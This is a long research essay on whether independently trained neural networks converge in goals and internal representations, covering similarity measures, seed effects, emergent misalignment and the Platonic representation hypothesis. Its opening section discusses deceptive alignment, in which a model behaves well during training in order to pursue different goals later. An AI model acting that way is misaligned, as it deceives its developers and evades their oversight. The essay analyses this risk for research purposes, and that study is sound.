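Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is a risk in both cases. A deceptively aligned model has different goals from its developers but behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. During training, it would behave just like a model that shared its developers' goals, so both would have the same loss.

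Hubinger's argument for high path dependence starts with a model that has picked up rough substitutes for the intended goal. As the model learns about the world, its knowledge of what training rewards soon becomes more accurate than its goals. Gradient descent could then improve performance by correcting the goals bit by bit, or by making the model aim at whatever it understands the training objective to be. Hubinger thinks both routes are long, and that turning the rough goals into long-term goals is a shorter one, because it gives the model a reason to do well in training so that it can pursue those goals afterwards.

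For low path dependence, Hubinger assumes that training finds the simplest model that performs well. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, whereas an honest model needs the right goal or a reliable way of identifying it. He concedes that a deceptive model needs extra reasoning to work out how to behave, so a preference for fast computation would count against it. But he doubts that developers could rely on such a preference without making their models less capable.

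Robert Kirk objected in the comments that a model can't have long-term goals unless it can already plan over long periods, so the change may not be small. He also pointed out that a deceptive model must represent the training objective to pretend to pursue it. An honest model could aim directly at that representation, which would make its goal about as simple as the deceptive model's. If both objections hold, deception has less of an advantage than Hubinger supposes, whether path dependence is high or low.

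Even on Hubinger's view, low path dependence would give little reassurance, because every seed might then produce a deceptive model. In that case, agreement between runs would show only that they had all gone wrong in the same way, as the BERT models did on passive sentences.

A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay doubted that machine learning as a whole has high or low path dependence. The commenter argued that some training processes clearly have high path dependence, and that developers could choose a process partly on this basis. The experiments on starting weights support the comment, since changing the step size or the weight decay greatly changed how much of the starting weights survived training. The commenter also said that low path dependence is hard to prove, because two models would have to match on practically every input.

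### What a model will pursue

A model's goals matter most in situations where different goals lead to different actions, and training may contain no such situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese is in the corner, heading for the corner works just as well as heading for the cheese. Every training method in the study produced agents that did well on such mazes, but some of these agents still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

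The study compared training methods rather than seeds, but it affects the four-premise argument in the same way. Two agents can have equal loss, or equal reward, and pursue different things. If "the same end" in the second premise means low loss, training runs often reach it, but that doesn't show that the trained models will pursue the same things.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how such goals depend on training history. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate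 the scores.

After the second round, agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the rounds could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Across all agents, though, a model that ignored the order predicted preferences almost as well as one that included it. Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, so their results concern the training history and don't measure how much goals vary by chance. Shape usually influenced their agents more than colour did, so Hubinger's colour rule doesn't hold for every network and task.

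Several recent studies do compare seeds, though only two or three at a time and only in fine-tuning:

- *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in language models after fine-tuning with three seeds. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, while scores on a general knowledge test varied somewhat less.
- *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that training a model to answer in a certain style also made it give more stereotyped answers. The increase was 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points for the three seeds, and only the largest was statistically clear.
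- *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests. Between two seeds, the rate of unsafe answers never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8.

The strongest evidence for convergence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varied how the step size changed during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss also behaved better on other questions. The largest such difference in behavior shrank as they tested on more questions, so they found no sign of a solution that fitted the bad advice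 equally well without the wider harm. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found some internal agreement. When the researchers ranked attention heads by their association with misaligned answers, three of the top five positions were the same in every fine-tuned model. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compared thirteen data sets and eight models, warns that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

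Zhang and colleagues also started all the runs in their step-size comparison from the same pretrained model, so the runs shared whatever pretraining had already determined. In Yang and Park's experiment, the pretraining seed accounted for most of the variation in how models generalized.

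## Learning the same internal representations

Yang and Park's copying experiment showed that runs with similar losses and answers can differ internally in ways that matter. It is hard to say how much they usually differ, because that depends on what counts as the same representation.

### Why units don't line up

Because the order of a layer's units is arbitrary, the unit for dogs' ears in one network could be anywhere in the same layer of another. Sorting the units would fix this if every unit had a counterpart, but it need not have one. Let *X* be a table of a layer's activity, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let *W* be the weights leading to the next layer, which receives *XW*. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that for any invertible matrix *A*,

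(*XA*)(*A*⁻¹*W*) = *XW*

A network could therefore have units that each respond to a mixture of ears and tails, and still pass on exactly the same thing.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on ImageNet from different seeds, all with an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in the same layer of another whose activity correlated with it most. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share without such a match rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, and was 75% in the fifth.

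Small groups of units matched better than single ones. In the first layer, a weighted sum of about five units from one network predicted a unit in the other fairly well, and in the second layer two or three were enough. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared small sets of patterns but divided them among their units differently. In deeper layers, even a weighted sum of all the units in one network predicted units in the other poorly, and the researchers could not explain why.

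### Four measures

Later measures compare whole layers. Let *X* and *Y* hold the activity of two layers on the same *n* inputs, with each column shifted to average zero.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in *X* and a weighted sum of the units in *Y* that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the pairs before it, and continues until it has as many pairs as the smaller layer has units, *p*. A common score is the average of these correlations:

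CCA = (*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + … + *ρ*<sub>*p*</sub>) / *p*

Multiplying either table by an invertible matrix doesn't change this score. The drawback of this property is that faint patterns count as much as strong ones. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that no measure with this property can distinguish between representations once a layer has as many independent units as there are inputs.

They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. In its linear form it is

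CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The table *Y*ᵀ*X* records how each unit in one layer varies with each unit in the other. The same score results from comparing which pairs of inputs the two networks treat as similar. Rotating all the activity, or scaling it all up equally, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction does not.

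Mutual nearest neighbours compares only which inputs lie close together. If *N*<sub>*X*</sub>(*i*) is the set of *k* inputs whose activity in the first layer is closest to that of input *i*, and *N*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*i*) is the corresponding set for the second layer, the score is

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*<sub>*X*</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*i*)| / *k*

The actual distances can change in any way that leaves each input with the same neighbours.

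Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, join the first *ℓ* layers of network *B* to the remaining layers of network *A*. They freeze both parts and train only a simple connecting layer *s*, usually a linear one. The stitching penalty is

min<sub>*s*</sub> Loss(*A*<sub>>*ℓ*</sub> ∘ *s* ∘ *B*<sub>≤*ℓ*</sub>) − Loss(*A*)

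A penalty of zero means that *A*'s later layers work as well with *B*'s early layers as with their own. Anything in *B*'s layer that *A*'s later layers don't need has no effect on the penalty. Adding 1,000 units of random noise to *B*'s layer, for example, would lower CKA, but the connecting layer could discard them.

The measures can disagree completely about a very small network. For example, a network can add two numbers using one hidden unit for each number and an output that sums the two units. For the inputs P = (0, 0), Q = (1, 0), R = (0, 3) and S = (1, 3), P and Q are each other's nearest neighbours, at a distance of 1, and so are R and S. In a second network, the first hidden unit is ten times as active and the output gives it a tenth of the weight, so the two networks give the same output for every input. But P is now 10 away from Q and only 3 away from R, so P's nearest neighbour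 is R, and Q's is S. With *k* = 1, the two networks have no neighbours in common.

| First unit multiplied by | CCA | CKA | Neighbour overlap | Stitching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

### What unrelated networks would score

A similarity score of 0.3 means little unless we know what two unrelated representations would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this null baseline is often well above zero and depends on the measure.

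The neighbour overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* inputs, because each of an input's *k* neighbours in one network has that probability of being among its *k* neighbours in the other. This is about 0.01 with 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, and a third in the example with four inputs.

For CKA, the baseline grows with the number of units, *d*, relative to the number of inputs, *n*. If all the units in both layers vary independently, the baseline is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of 100 units would score about 0.09, two of 1,000 units about 0.5, and two of 4,000 units about 0.8. Real units are correlated, which usually lowers these figures, but wider networks can still look more alike simply because they have more units. Kornblith and colleagues reported that CKA between seeds approached 1 as layers got wider, and some of that trend may come from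 the measure itself.

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores were independent and normally distributed around the baseline, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above it by chance, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so chance raises the best score by less than this, but it still raises it more for deeper networks.

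Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the inputs:

1. Compute the score exactly as one intends to report it, for instance as the maximum over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of one network's activity tables, so that its response to one photograph is paired with the other network's response to a different one. Use the same shuffle in every layer, and compute the maximum again.
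3. Repeat this many times, say 200.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold *τ*. At most about 5% of unrelated pairs will exceed it.
5. Report (score − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

For example, if the best raw score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20, and a perfect match still gets 1.

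This test is easy for two runs of the same recipe to pass. Shuffling removes every connection between the two networks, including the similarity that comes from processing the same photographs. A layer of random weights roughly preserves which photographs resemble each other, so even two untrained networks could pass easily. Showing that training made two runs alike would also require comparing them before training.

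### Image classifiers from different seeds

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten 10-layer networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one at the same depth. The depths matched 99.3% of the time when they measured similarity with CKA, but only 1.4% of the time with average CCA, which is worse than guessing.

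A measure does well on this test if it gives the result the researchers expected. The test shows only that matching layers are more alike than other layers, and they may still not be very alike. Kornblith and colleagues found that the networks mainly shared their few strongest patterns of activity. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

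Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, measured how similar networks are when they differ only in their starting weights. They trained ten networks of each design and showed each network 1,000 photographs, 100 from each class. For every layer, they listed the distances between the network's responses to the two photographs in each of the 499,500 possible pairs. They measured the similarity of two networks at a layer by the squared correlation between their lists.

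The lists nearly matched in the first layer, but in the last layer of one design their squared correlation fell to 0.44. The drop was about as large as when the networks trained on entirely separate photographs of the same classes. The 0.44 figure depends on the distance measure, and ordinary straight-line distance gave 0.74. The lowest value was 0.71 for a second design and 0.62 for AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet.

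Most of the disagreement was within classes. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each class and compared only the ten averages, the squared correlation in that last layer rose from 0.44 to 0.88. Low loss requires a network to separate cats from ships, but not to arrange the cat images in any particular way. They also found that, by this measure, the networks' representations diverged as gradient descent improved their accuracy.

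Stitching gives much stronger evidence of convergence. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, using different seeds. Stitching each pair together raised error by at most about 3 percentage points at every layer, even where CKA was low. The connecting layer alone didn't explain this result, because stitching in an untrained network raised error much more, especially at later layers. Bansal and colleagues concluded that SGD favours solutions with "essentially the same internal representations".

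That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to name the colour of plain coloured squares and another to read grey handwritten digits. They then trained a connecting layer so that the second network would read each colour as a particular digit. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own, and the stitched network sorted the squares with 100% accuracy, although they contained no digits. Replacing the first network's activity with ten clusters of random numbers worked just as well.

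Smith and colleagues had to train the connecting layer on a task that the second network had never seen, which Bansal and colleagues did not do. The trick also works only when the activity already separates the classes, so it probably casts more doubt on successful stitching at late layers than at early ones. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the problem to ordinary stitching ignoring which changes in the input each network disregards, and it proposes a version that takes them into account.

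### Language models from different seeds

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) returned to single units, or neurons. They took five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, trained from different seeds, and recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others. As a baseline, they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons in place of single neurons. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

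In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, about 1.3%. The share was 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but the neurons that passed were unusual in other ways. They were active on few inputs, had large weights, and usually had a clear meaning. One was active just after a comma, for example, and another in medical text. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that such neurons appear early in training and mostly remain universal. Removing them changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing the others changed them little. If so, the few neurons that recur across seeds have a disproportionately large effect on the model's predictions.

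*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention each token in a document receives in different models, after removing the effect of the token's position. Agreement averaged 0.82 across 225 pairs of Pythia models of the same size but with different seeds. It was 0.97 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and 0.76 between models from different laboratories trained on different data. Changing the seed therefore seems to alter this pattern more than fine-tuning does, though the comparison is rough because the Pythia scores come from longer texts.

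*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a much higher figure, a correlation above 0.99 between runs from three seeds, for the table of CKA scores between each network's layers. This shows only that activity changes by similar amounts from layer to layer in every run, which could be true even if the activity itself had nothing in common.

The tools used to look inside a network can also depend on a random seed. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares autoencoders that differ only in their training seed. With a list of 512 features, 91.8% had a match in the other autoencoder, but with 32,768 the share fell to 54.5%. If someone compared two language models by such features, part of the difference would come from the autoencoders.

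### Different algorithms for one task

Small networks trained on modular addition can learn different internal solutions. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Trained networks typically place the numbers around a circle, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found two ways they then use it.

In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers to get the result. In the "pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points. The average of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that angle gives 6. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other, like 0 and 6, because their average is the centre of the circle and has no direction, so these networks need several circles with the numbers in different orders. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture or the initialization could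 switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks used both.

These networks also show how little a similarity score can reveal about the algorithm. A clock network and a pizza network could arrange the numbers on identical circles, and every measure would give those layers a perfect score. Two clock networks could also use different circles. If one puts the numbers in their usual order, the neighbours of 0 are 1 and 11. If the other advances five hours for every number, they are 5 and 7. Neighbour overlap (with *k* = 2), CKA and CCA would then all be zero, although both networks use the same algorithm.

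The seed can affect which circle a network uses. In *Context Staircase* (2026), ten runs with the same data and settings arranged their tokens differently, each dominated by a pattern that repeats at a different frequency. The statistics of the data determined which patterns were available, and the seed determined which one each run adopted. Such runs count as reaching the same end only if the end is described as "a pattern of this family" rather than as the particular pattern.

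### One function, many hidden layers

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear operations. With two layers, its output for an input *x* is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, and its hidden activity is *W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *A*,

(*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁

so the same function is compatible with infinitely many hidden representations. The stretched version of the adding network is an example. Since the function never determines the representation here, any agreement between runs must come from something else.

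Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied what that could be in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They found that neither low error on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs forces a network to adopt a particular kind of representation. Robustness to noise in the weights does. The network that computes *abx* shows why. Suppose it has learned to double its input, and someone adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both weights. The expected loss on the training example is then

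0.01(*a*² + *b*²) + 0.0001

which is 0.040 for the weights (1.41, 1.41) and 0.096 for (3.03, 0.66). The two networks are equally good without noise, but the balanced one tolerates it better.

In larger linear networks, keeping the weights small has a similar effect and also removes information that the output doesn't need. If the adding network had the smallest possible weights, both of its hidden units would carry multiples of the sum rather than the original numbers. All such networks have a CKA of 1 with each other, because their hidden activity is the same apart from a rotation. Their individual units can still differ, since rotating the hidden activity doesn't change the size of the weights.

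Whether ordinary training reaches this kind of solution depends partly on weight decay and the size of the starting weights. Weight decay favours it directly. Without decay, gradient descent with tiny steps leaves *W*₁*W*₁ᵀ − *W*₂ᵀ*W*₂ unchanged, which is the matrix version of *a*² − *b*² in the small network. If the starting weights are very small, this difference stays nearly zero and the layers end up balanced. Large starting weights can leave the layers permanently unbalanced. Das and colleagues found that in their image classifiers, larger starting weights led to larger final weights under SGD with a low step size, whereas Adam produced final weights of roughly the same size from any starting scale.

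### Traces of the seed

According to *Transformers Are Born Biased*, a trained language model's seed can be identified from its token preferences, but this trace could be very faint. Suppose the initial and final preferences for 50,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.02. Correlations between unrelated preferences would be around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.0045, so 0.02 would still stand out. Being able to identify the seed therefore doesn't show that the seed has much effect on what the model does.

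Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the numbers contained no mention of owls. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models, except with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share an initialization.

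Base models differ in more than their seed, so a test with small digit classifiers is more informative. Cloud and colleagues gave each network extra outputs that had nothing to do with digits. They trained a "teacher" on digits, then trained a "student" to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of pure noise. The student could then recognize more than half of real digits if it had started from the same random weights as the teacher, but it learned almost nothing about digits if it had started from different ones.

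The reason is clearest for small changes. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by Δ. The matrix *J* records how the outputs on some input respond to small changes in the weights, so the teacher's outputs on that input change by about *J*Δ. If the student takes a small gradient step towards those new outputs, its weights change in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The component of this step along the teacher's own change is proportional to

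Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²

which can't be negative, whatever the input is. Imitating the teacher on anything at all therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher in weight space. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and the argument no longer applies.

The failure between seeds also shows that the seeds' starting weights differ by more than the order of the hidden units. If the student's starting weights were the teacher's with the hidden units shuffled within each layer, each of the student's units would change exactly as its counterpart would in an unshuffled student, because gradient descent treats all the units in a layer alike. The shuffled student would therefore learn just as much about digits.

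## The Platonic representation hypothesis

Runs of one recipe share their data, architecture and loss, so they might end up alike for many reasons. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that even networks trained on different data, for different objectives and on different kinds of input, such as photographs and text, are converging on one representation as they become larger and more capable. It proposes that this representation is a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, which here correspond to the photographs and sentences. If the hypothesis is right, training leads to a common representation even when runs differ in much more than their random seed.

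### Matching photographs with captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by their neighbour overlap on 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks were more alike than weaker models. However, 49 of the 78 had the same small architecture, and each was trained on a different image dataset, often a synthetic one. The weaker models may therefore be less alike partly because they were trained on different images.

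The main experiment compared vision models with language models. Language models can't take photographs as input, so the researchers gave them the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia photographs and gave the vision models the photographs themselves. They measured neighbour overlap by comparing each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest in the language model, and kept the best score over all pairs of layers.

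The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were trained on various tasks, such as naming objects, filling in hidden patches or matching pictures with text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, so the models agreed on average on fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

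### Three proposed causes

One proposed cause is that each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so few work for many tasks. For example, a network that tells dogs from cats can ignore the background unless it must also recognize places. The results for CLIP, the vision model trained to match pictures with text, fit this idea. It was the most similar to the language models, and it became less similar after further training on naming objects alone.

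Huh and colleagues also suggest that larger networks are more likely to find the common solution. If a best representation exists, a small network may be unable to express it, so two small networks may settle on different approximations.

The remaining cause is a preference for simple solutions. The argument depends on it because networks that compute the same function can still have different hidden representations, so tasks alone can't make the representations converge. Huh and colleagues attribute the preference partly to weight decay and similar techniques, and partly to a tendency deep networks have even without them.

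### A table of what occurs together

To explain what the common representation could be, Huh and colleagues describe an idealized world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each kind of event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that two observations from nearby moments are *a* and *b*, and let *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) be how common each is overall. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

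PMI(*a*, *b*) = log ( *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) )

This is positive if the two occur together more often than chance would produce.

A contrastive learner is a network that learns to distinguish pairs from nearby moments from pairs drawn at random. Suppose it scores each pair by multiplying the two representations *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) unit by unit and adding up the results. Its loss is lowest when

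*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = PMI(*a*, *b*) + *c*

where *c* is the same for all pairs. For example, suppose that buses and bus stops each make up 10% of events, and that 4% of nearby pairs consist of a bus and then a bus stop, instead of the 1% expected by chance. Their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. Because each picture corresponds to exactly one sentence, a network that sees only pictures faces the same table of PMI values as one that reads only sentences. If training succeeds, both networks will measure similarity in the same way.

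The argument requires every observation to preserve all the information about the event. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues concede that no image could easily convey a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the amount of shared information to limit how similar the representations can become. In a small test, longer captions brought language models' representations closer to those of vision models.

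The networks must also be able to reproduce the PMI table exactly. Huh and colleagues prove this only for a special case in which no two different kinds of event occur together more often than chance, which would exclude the buses and bus stops. They think a weaker condition would probably be enough.

Some evidence for the idea comes from colours. The researchers counted how often pixels of two colours lay close together in photographs and used the pointwise mutual information (PMI) values to arrange the colours in space. Language models' representations of colour words gave roughly the same arrangement, and both resembled how people perceive colours.

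*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. This is a fair objection to the phrase "model of reality", but in the idealized argument the networks do converge on something definite, the table of PMI values.

### The dispute of 2026

Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the same kind of photographs and captions. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the original hypothesis because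 two networks that agree on all distances must agree on all neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether shared neighbours show even that much. Among only 1,024 photographs, a picture's nearest neighbour may be quite unlike it, and two models may agree on it because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, a vision model might pick another car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Enlarging the collection to 15 million reduced the overlap between a vision model and a language model from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap fell much less between models that worked on the same kind of input.

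The overlap between the vision model and the language model also held steady when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They concluded that such models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They found that recent, stronger language models were no longer getting closer to vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that convergence does continue for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough.

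You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected to the way Gröger and colleagues had contrasted local with global similarity. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so the two measures differ in two respects at once. You and her or his co-authors separated these with a two-by-two design:

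| | Do the networks link the same inputs? | Are the linked inputs also equally far apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Neighbour overlap | Neighbour overlap, weighted by agreement in distance |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement in distance |

A minimum spanning tree joins all the inputs using links with the smallest possible total length. For *n* inputs it has *n* − 1 links, and the overlap is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common. In the weighted versions, a shared link doesn't count as 1 but as

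exp(−|log *d*<sub>*X*</sub> − log *d*<sub>*Y*</sub>| / *τ*)

where *d*<sub>*X*</sub> and *d*<sub>*Y*</sub> are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling each network's distances to a common standard. The tolerance *τ* sets how closely the lengths have to agree. The last two columns of the table give the average score as a percentage of the unweighted one.

| Tolerance *τ* | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
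|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline was inevitable, since the weights can only lower a score, so the trend with model size is more informative. Without the weights, both local and global overlap generally rose with size, even after the shuffling correction. As the tolerance shrank, this rise flattened at both scales. You and colleagues concluded that the relations between inputs converge locally and globally, but that distances converge much less.

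A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the global measure mostly repeats a local one. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise swapping that link in for a longer one would shorten the tree. These links made up about 88% of those the trees shared.

Shi and colleagues also questioned the evidence against global convergence. In the LLaMA family, the shuffling correction had turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). They traced this reversal to taking the best score over all layers. When they compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end, the correction did not reverse the trend. Whether the overall geometry converges is therefore still open.

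Results from other kinds of data don't settle the question either. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on EEG recordings of human brain activity. The models that captured the recordings better were closer to language models by CKA, but not consistently closer by neighbour overlap, the reverse of the Aristotelian pattern. The study covered only 14 models and six people.

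The choice of captions also affects measured similarity. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats CKA as the product of three factors, which are how well the two models' representations of scenes match and how consistently each model represents different observations of the same scene. If the match is 0.5 and the consistencies are 0.8 and 0.6, the measured CKA is 0.24. A language model could therefore raise its score just by becoming less sensitive to wording. Correcting for consistency changed the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with model size.

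### Similarity before training

Even untrained networks can pass the shuffling test, so they make a useful second baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and made the same comparison with untrained models, whose weights were random. Average CKA was higher among the untrained models (0.864) than among the trained ones (0.612).

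The width of the models may have inflated both CKA figures, but neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435). Usama and Chang infer that the models start out similar because they share an architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

This is a serious problem for anyone who attributes high similarity between language models to training. It matters less for comparisons of photographs with captions, because the two untrained networks would receive inputs with little obvious resemblance. The hypothesis also concerns what happens as trained models improve. Networks could become less similar early in training and more similar later, as the larger Pythia models did in their answers.

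Another result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The models' neighbour overlap was higher on problems that most of them got wrong (0.645) than on problems that most got right (0.584). If models became alike by representing reality correctly, one would expect more overlap on the problems they got right. CKA did show that pattern for mathematics, which Usama and Chang suggest is because few methods give correct answers there.

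### Shared attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why networks might agree on neighbours but not on distances. They suppose that every object has a small number of attributes, and that a network represents the object roughly as a sum of directions, one for each attribute. An object's attributes are the same for every network, but the directions, the strength of each attribute and the amount of noise depend on the network.

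If the directions are nearly at right angles and there is little noise, the similarity between objects 1 and 2 is approximately

Σ *m*₁ᵢ *m*₂ᵢ

where the sum covers only the attributes they share, and *m*₁ᵢ and *m*₂ᵢ are the strengths of attribute *i* in each. A dog and a wolf share "animal" and "furry", while a dog and a bus might share nothing. Every such network would then place the dog closer to the wolf than to the bus, but how much closer would depend on the strengths.

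To test this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from image and text models, and found that these features often matched across the two kinds of model better than the raw activations did. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as one would expect if noise shrinks with more data. Fehlauer and colleagues similarly found that runs with different seeds agreed most on common tokens. On this account, models converge mainly because their data describe the same things, and the details of training mostly add differences.

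### What the shared structure is about

Even if two networks had identical tables of similarities, they might not represent the same thing. The distances between four towns, for example, could be proportional to those between four pegs on a board. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to make this kind of objection. Suppose an internal state occurs when a network sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "dogs or badly lit horses" and always be right. Two networks could share this state and all its apparent errors, and no similarity score would show which of the two it represents.

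One influential answer is that a state's content depends on what the system evolved to use it for. Nicholas Shea extends this to functions that a system acquires by learning from feedback, so the account could apply to trained networks. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how later parts of a network use a representation.

The objection matters to the argument about plasticity only if the common end is supposed to be a model of reality, because networks can arrive at the same pattern of similarities whatever the pattern is about. But on a functional account, we have to know what training selects a representation for before we can say what it represents, so its content can't be independent evidence of what training aims at.

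### An end that nobody wrote into the loss

Huh and colleagues compared networks trained on different losses, so the structure these networks share isn't the minimum of any one loss. No engineer instructed the language models to arrange captions the way vision models arrange photographs, either. Whether a shared end point like this can count as a goal depends on how one defines a goal.

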